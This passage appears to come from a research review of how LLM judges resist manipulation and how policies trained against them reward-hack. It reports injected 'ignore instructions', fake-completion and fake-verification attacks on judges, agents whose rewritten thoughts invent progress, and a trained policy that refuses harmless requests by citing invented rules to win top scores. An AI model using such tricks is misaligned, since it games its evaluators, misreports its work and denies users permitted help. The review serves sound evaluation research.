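JudgeLM-13B, a model fine-tuned for grading, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 62.3%. The rates were 71.3% for GPT-4o, 82.8% for GPT-5 and 92.1% for gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. However, JudgeLM-13B's rate ranged from 26.7% to 95.8% depending on the attack, so it wasn't consistently robust either.

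These rates need some care, because an attack on a judge that scores single responses counts as a success whenever

0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in measured quality) > 0

The judge scores from 1 to 10, and a separate program measures quality from 0 to 1. Subtracting the change in quality from the change in the judge's score is sensible when an attack happens to improve the response, but it can also count an attack as successful when the judge's score hasn't changed. For example, if a judge gives a bad translation 2 out of 10 both before and after an attack, and the added text lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45, the result is 0.05 and the attack counts as a success.

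The average size of the increase is therefore more informative. Adjusted for quality, it was equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 10 for GPT-5, 1.7 for JudgeLM-13B and 2.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-4o had the smallest increase. By this measure GPT-5 looks fairly robust, but gpt-oss-120B still looks weak. An attack that tells the judge to ignore its earlier instructions raised gpt-oss-120B's adjusted score by 8.6 points.

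This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and training. In a separate, more revealing experiment, Li, Xu and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one instructing the judge to write its own answer first, consider several criteria and explain its verdict. The judge chose between a good reference translation and a bad one containing an attack. The table shows how often it failed to choose the reference.

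| Judge | Fake completion, plain prompt | Fake completion, answer first | Fake reasoning, plain prompt | Fake reasoning, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 15.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 40.8% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.8% |

The longer prompt nearly eliminated failures under the "fake reasoning" attack, which supplies a ready-made argument for the bad response. A judge that has already written its own translation probably relies less on a supplied argument. But the same prompt made two of the judges far more vulnerable to "fake completion", which falsely indicates that the judge has finished its task and gives it a new one.

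Changing the prompt's wording can reduce this weakness. The researchers replaced parts of the longer prompt one at a time, keeping the instruction to answer first, and lowered Mistral's failure rate under the fake completion attack to 14.2%. They tuned the new prompt against that attack, so it might work less well against others. Against a combination of several attacks, it lowered Mistral's failure rate from 87.1% to 38.3%, only slightly below the 42.5% with the plain prompt.

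### How do newer models do?

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons on recent frontier models. In one test, the wrong response ended with a note telling the judge that someone had verified it and it deserved the better rating. The judges' instructions told them to ignore such claims. The table includes DReX-Max, a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text.

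| Judge | Writes reasoning | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | No | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No | 65.6% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 84.0% | Not tested |
| DReX-Max | No | 83.7% | 0.0% |

Reasoning clearly helped on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult pairs in which one response is correct. It also made verdicts depend less on the order of the responses. When Subramanian swapped the order, GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed 9.7% of its verdicts, while the judges with reasoning changed 1.4% to 2.6%.

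Whether reasoning helps judges resist the note is much less clear. The attack used 300 examples, so the difference between GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning is about three verdicts. Both versions resisted well, as did DReX-Max, which doesn't write any reasoning. Haiku's accuracy even rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, apparently because it treated the note as a reason to distrust the response. Reasoning evidently isn't necessary for resisting this attack. It might still help small models, but Subramanian didn't test Qwen3.5-4B with both reasoning and the note.

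Subtler changes had a larger effect. Fake citations altered roughly 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes text, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. One kind of citation rewrite often changed the answer's substance too, so the effect of the citations alone may be smaller.

Rewriting the better response in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed most of these judges' verdicts. Even Opus 5.5 kept only about 42% of its verdicts after the sad rewrites. The results barely changed when Subramanian included only the rewrites that two models both rated as preserving the content.

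An attacker usually can't make a competitor's response sound angry, so the tone test measures a bias more than it simulates an attack. But training can change a policy's own tone, and if a judge penalizes sadness this heavily, the policy may learn to sound cheerful whether or not its answers improve.

### Can the developer's own instructions mislead a reasoning judge?

A judge can also be too sensitive to how its task is framed. Laddha and colleagues gave five judges six personas, such as a strict examiner or a lenient one, and measured the gap between each judge's best and worst accuracy.

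| Judge | Gap with 10 tokens | Gap with 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.06 points | 11.74 points |
| Phi-4 | 0.55 points | 1.36 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 points | 0.49 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 points | 0.30 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.49 points | 6.15 points |

A long reasoning budget made Phi-4-mini much more sensitive to the persona. The strict persona lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% by leading it to doubt correct answers. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the persona can influence the reasoning at each extra token. But the gap narrowed for two of the five judges, so longer reasoning doesn't always increase sensitivity.

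The personas were in the system prompt, which the developer controls, so this test is weak evidence of what a policy could do through its responses. The personas' effect still matters in practice, because a few words about strictness can change the rewards for an entire training run.

### Judging an agent by its own account

Some responses include their own reasoning. An agent booking a hotel online, for example, may write a thought before each click, and a judge often reads these thoughts along with screenshots of the pages. *Gaming the Judge* tests whether an agent can improve its grade just by describing its work more favorably.

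*Gaming the Judge* (2026) covers 800 records of agents doing web tasks. A language model rewrote the agents' thoughts but left every action and screenshot unchanged. In one example, the task required a stay starting on March 30 but the agent clicked March 31. In the original thought, the agent noted only that it needed to select March 30. In the rewritten thought, it claimed to have done so, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success.

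Inventing progress like this was the most effective strategy, raising the false positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and for the reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Sounding more confident raised it by 5 to 10 points. Two other reasoning models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were more robust, apparently because they made better use of the screenshots. Training a model to reason therefore didn't ensure that it would check the evidence.

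Invented claims of progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points when it saw screenshots and by 17.5 points when it got written descriptions of them instead. Misreading the images therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

More thinking made Claude Sonnet 4 harder to fool, though budgets beyond 8,000 tokens brought less benefit. Invented progress raised its false positive rate by about 36% with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens and 22% with 8,000. For confident language, the increases were 23% and 12%. These appear to be increases relative to the original rate, not percentage points. Going from 4 votes to 32 had a smaller effect on GPT-4o, reducing the increase due to invented progress from about 93% to 84%.

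Some defenses mostly made the judges stricter. A prompt warning against trusting the agent's thoughts reduced the increase in GPT-4o's false positive rate from 27 points to 18. But strong warnings like this, or removing the thoughts, also made judges miss more of the genuine successes, by 10 to 20 points. The thoughts often help a judge understand what an agent was doing, so hiding them removes useful evidence as well as false claims.

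### Training the reasoning on manipulated responses

General reasoning training doesn't specifically reward a judge for ignoring persuasive but irrelevant text. A developer could add that reward by combining reasoning with adversarial training.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a method for training a judge to reason before choosing between two responses. The method adds features that often mislead judges to pairs of responses. GPT-4o writes example reasoning for 100 pairs with each type of feature, and the judge first learns to imitate it. The judge is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it writes several chains of thought for the same pair and earns a reward for those that lead to the correct choice. This should favor reasoning that separates quality from the misleading feature.

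The reinforcement learning stage matters because imitation alone may teach the judge only to copy the appearance of careful reasoning. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning to make reasoning more robust to bias, argues that imitation limits a model to fixed patterns, while reinforcement learning lets it find better strategies. The results for R1 and R1-70B under false authority are consistent with this, since R1-70B learned by imitation and R1 mainly by reinforcement learning. But this is weak evidence, because it is one noisy comparison between models of very different sizes.

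This kind of training rewards the judge based on its verdict, so the judge may still reach the right choice through a shortcut. If every long response in the training data were the worse one, for example, the judge could learn to reject long responses without checking them. The manipulations also come from a fixed list, so the training has the same limitation as Master-RM's truncated solutions, which gave little extra protection against new strings.

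Training a judge to grade doesn't guarantee robustness either. After fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' verifier, which writes out its reasoning, was more accurate but also easier to fool.

### Why do the results disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Reasoning helps when it gives the judge evidence that doesn't depend on the response, such as its own calculation. It helps less when the judge must weigh qualities like style or completeness. Li, Xu and colleagues found that attacks on four ordinary judges succeeded about 70% to 74% of the time on summaries of text and code, and 28% to 31% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. A judge with a reference answer is a special case because it already has such evidence and mainly needs to check that the response contains a matching answer.

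Model size matters because reasoning only helps a judge that can do it well. Even with thinking, the smallest model in Jayarao and colleagues' tests scored below the 50% expected from guessing on difficult chat and safety questions. But a judge that can solve problems must also apply its reasoning to the response it is scoring. The larger Qwen2.5 judge could solve problems, yet it still had a 95.5% false positive rate on GSM8K.

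The experiments also define robustness differently. A judge that keeps the same verdict after an irrelevant change can be wrong both times, and one that resists a fixed sentence can still fail against a sentence chosen to exploit it. None of these experiments ran an adaptive attack on the same judge with and without reasoning. Such a test would take a lot of compute, because the judge would have to write a full chain of thought before the attacker learned whether each attempt worked. A policy trained on the judge's scores gets that feedback on every response it writes.

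## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge?

In a March 2026 study, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained small reasoning and non-reasoning judges to imitate a gold judge, then trained policies against them. Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Policies trained against the best reasoning judges got steadily higher scores from the gold judge, but one of them had learned to refuse harmless requests and convince the gold judge that refusing was correct. A later study with a different gold judge found that policies trained against non-reasoning judges were usually better, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the first result.

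### Learning from the gold judge

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, set to its highest reasoning effort. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because they could read its chain of thought. It scored about 164,000 responses to everyday instructions with no answer key, such as requests for essays or advice.

The small judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters to limit costs, first learned to imitate the gold judge's chain of thought as well as its score. This is called distillation. They then practiced with reinforcement learning, where the reward for a valid score was

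1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

Here s is the gold judge's score, ŝ is the small judge's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. A judge that gives 5 where the gold judge gave 8 gets a reward of about 0.89, and one that gives an invalid score gets −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly, which reduced the share of malformed output from 5–10% to less than 1%.

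The team trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps on new instructions. The gold judge then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 test instructions.

### Scores that keep rising

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from those judges. Their gold scores rose at first but then fell sharply. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested with that judge and the Llama policy.

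Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their gold scores rose too. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which a shorter experiment would have missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had found an effective strategy by the time the rise sped up.

Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak gold score than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart. Their gold scores still fell after the peak, though by less.

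### A refusal that earns the top score

The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got its high scores by refusing to do the task. In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refuses, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then adds a line that marks the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that forbids essays and advice on habits.

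The gold judge treated the invented rule as real almost from the start of its reasoning. It judged the refusal appropriate, found nothing adversarial in it, and gave it a 9. Models like gpt-oss-120b learn to refuse forbidden requests, which may be why a fake rule can make a useless response look like good behavior.

Liu and colleagues had expected some manipulation, so their prompt enclosed each response in markers and told the judge to treat any response written to get a high score as very poor. After finding the trick, they changed the prompt's structure and added rules aimed at the trick, but the gold judge still missed it. They read more than 100 of the policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

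This was reward hacking too, but the gold judge couldn't detect it. A developer who relied on the gold score would have kept training and chosen one of the worst versions of the policy.

### Fooling GPT-4.1 as well

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard prompts, mostly on programming and mathematics. The table shows scores after a standard adjustment for style, where 50% means that a model is rated as good as the baseline.

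| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B didn't reach this level on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Training against the same judge may therefore not always produce a trick this effective.

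The pairwise judge compares two responses at a time, and each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. The resulting policy used a different strategy that also worked on hard prompts. Without the style adjustment, it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

In one example, the user wants a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy writes a script and then adds stricter instructions that the user never gave, such as using exactly two headings and ending with the word "done". It supplies a second copy that follows these instructions and adds dozens of lines announcing the end of the text.

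GPT-4.1 treated the invented requirements as the user's. The benchmark's prompt told it to write its own answer before judging, but that answer also followed the invented requirements, using the two headings and ending with "done". GPT-4.1 then marked down the baseline's response for ignoring them. Answering first therefore gives little protection if the response can change which question the judge answers.

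### What did the reasoning judges need?

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the judge's training mattered and found that the ability to reason before scoring was not enough. When they used an ordinary Qwen3-4B model as a reasoning judge, without training it on the gold judge's verdicts, the gold score rose only slightly. Judges trained with reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating the gold judge's reasoning, were no better than non-reasoning judges at preventing reward hacking.

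Training against judges that reasoned for longer produced better policies. The team distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Policies trained against the low-effort judge earned high rewards soonest and showed the most reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially the one based on Qwen2.5, and policies trained against the high-effort judge got the highest scores from the gold judge.

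Rubrics didn't stop policies from learning to exploit a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each instruction, and the non-reasoning judge saw those criteria both in its own training and while grading the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the rubric itself is incomplete. In an experiment on medical questions, frontier models following the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while frontier models judging without it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

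### Equal agreement, opposite results

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 test responses. The agreement score is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | How it learned | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | Gold scores | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | Gold scores | 89.7 | Fell |
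| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, about 200 tokens | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Better, but below the 982-token judge |
| 8B, about 982 tokens | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
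| 4B, reasoning | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The rubric-aided judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than any other in the table, yet policies still exploited it. The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained only with reinforcement learning had almost identical agreement, but the gold scores of policies trained against them moved in opposite directions. Agreement on a fixed set of responses therefore predicted training outcomes poorly. One likely reason is that ordinary models wrote the test responses, which probably contained few fake rules or other tricks that a policy might discover.

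Lyu and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison of a verifier with its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one.

A judge's accuracy does sometimes predict how well it resists manipulation, though. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small policies on school mathematics against non-reasoning judges that had no reference answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Against the smaller policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, compared with 47% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

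Wang measured the judges on the policies' own answers, which may be why accuracy was more informative in that study. Its judges also differed more in ability than most of those in the table above. Even so, judges of similar accuracy from different model families could differ widely in how much a policy fooled them.

### More robust, or just more like the gold judge?

Liu and colleagues' main result has two possible explanations. Reasoning may have made the judges harder to fool, so that only a trick good enough to fool the gold judge would work on them. Or distillation may have trained them to grade like the gold judge, including its mistakes, so that the same outputs fooled both.

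The failure of judges trained with reinforcement learning alone favors the second reading. Those judges also reasoned, but policies found tricks that worked on them and not on the gold judge. The benefit of longer reasoning fits both readings, because a judge that imitates 982 tokens of the gold judge's reasoning has more chances to check a response and also copies more of the gold judge's way of evaluating responses.

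Liu and colleagues avoided using a Qwen3 model as the gold judge so that it wouldn't share the small judges' biases, but distillation partly undid that separation. A useful follow-up would be to distill the small judges from another developer's model and have people grade the policies trained against them.

### A different gold judge reverses the ranking

The most comparable study reached the opposite result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit users' votes, gave its verdicts without reasoning.

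At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than the non-reasoning judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against non-reasoning judges peaked higher in the gold judge's ratings. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the higher-rated policy would win about two thirds of comparisons. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained against non-reasoning judges.

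Further training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold judge did best. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasoned, and the judges that copied its reasoning did best. Judges that answered immediately usually did better in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold judge also answered immediately. This fits the view that a judge's similarity to the gold judge matters more than whether it reasons.

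Other explanations are possible. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, which also worked badly for Liu and colleagues. Most of the runs in Raychev's study lasted about 460 steps, too short for the late surge that appeared in the earlier study. The two groups also trained the policies with different methods.

A check with another judge suggests that the gold ratings exaggerated the advantage of the non-reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks. Stories from policies trained against non-reasoning judges won 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other, compared with about 27 and 33 expected from the gold ratings. The samples are small, and no humans rated the stories, so it's unclear which kind of judge led to better stories.

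### Blind spots that judges share without copying

Copying can't fully explain why the refusal trick worked on GPT-4.1, because the small judges weren't trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may have similar weaknesses. But models from different developers also share some weaknesses.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the share of its answers that the model accepted from 72% to 94% but left accuracy unchanged.

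Judges that weren't used in this training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen3 model. Requiring a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to all agree still let through 55% of wrong answers. A gold judge from another family is therefore only a partial safeguard.

Zhou found a much better defense for mathematics. With a prompt to solve the problem and compare, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, the rate fell to 1.2%. If the judge's answer is truly independent and it accepts only exact matches, then

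false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

A judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept wrong answers on at most 7% of them, and only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. This protection depends on having a single answer to match, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or advice. Another approach is to train a critic to point out flaws to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that this slowed reward hacking in mathematics.

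### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The quality of a judge's reasoning may predict its value in training better than the accuracy of its verdicts does. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B (unrelated to the RRM training method), whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. But a policy trained against Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained against RRM-32B got much worse on tests of mathematics, coding and general ability.

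The difference showed up in the judges' explanations. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to an upset user, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained against that judge would learn to add bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each explanation contained the main reason given in a reference judgment. They then calculated

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons)

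On one set of human preferences, RRM-32B had 74.7% accuracy, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had unsound reasons. Its fidelity, the share of all verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned, was therefore 30.6%, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges used to train policies, fidelity correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.92 to 0.96, while accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, several of which the researchers had trained specifically to give better reasons.

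By the same measure, 37.9% of gpt-oss-120b's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, almost as high a share as for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. A judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may pick up bad reasons along with good ones. The figure depends on what Gemini 3 Pro counted as the right reason, and a verdict can have more than one right reason.

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also reports that training on verdicts alone makes a judge's reasoning less consistent with human reasoning. This may help explain why reinforcement learning alone worked badly for Liu and colleagues.

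Lai and colleagues then rewarded a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. A policy trained against this judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, up from 53.9 before training, while one trained against a judge rewarded for verdicts alone averaged 59.4. Some of the largest gains over the starting policy were on benchmarks graded by language models, including Arena-Hard, whose grader Liu and colleagues' policy had learned to fool. But the policy also outscored the one trained against the verdict-only judge on three mathematics and science tests with fixed answers, which are much harder to game.

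### How much computing does a reasoning judge need?

A reasoning judge roughly doubled the hardware needed for policy training. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours. The judge averaged 982 tokens per verdict, so grading more than a million responses would require over a billion tokens of reasoning, while a non-reasoning judge only has to output a score.

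Training the judge takes extra compute. Distillation took 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning took another 640 to 1,280. These figures exclude the compute the gold judge used to score the training data and explain its verdicts.

Pairwise judging takes much more compute. Scoring eight responses individually takes eight verdicts, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long on the same hardware, which would bring a full run to around 46,000 GPU-hours, so they tested pairwise judging only with 8-billion-parameter judges and the Llama policy.
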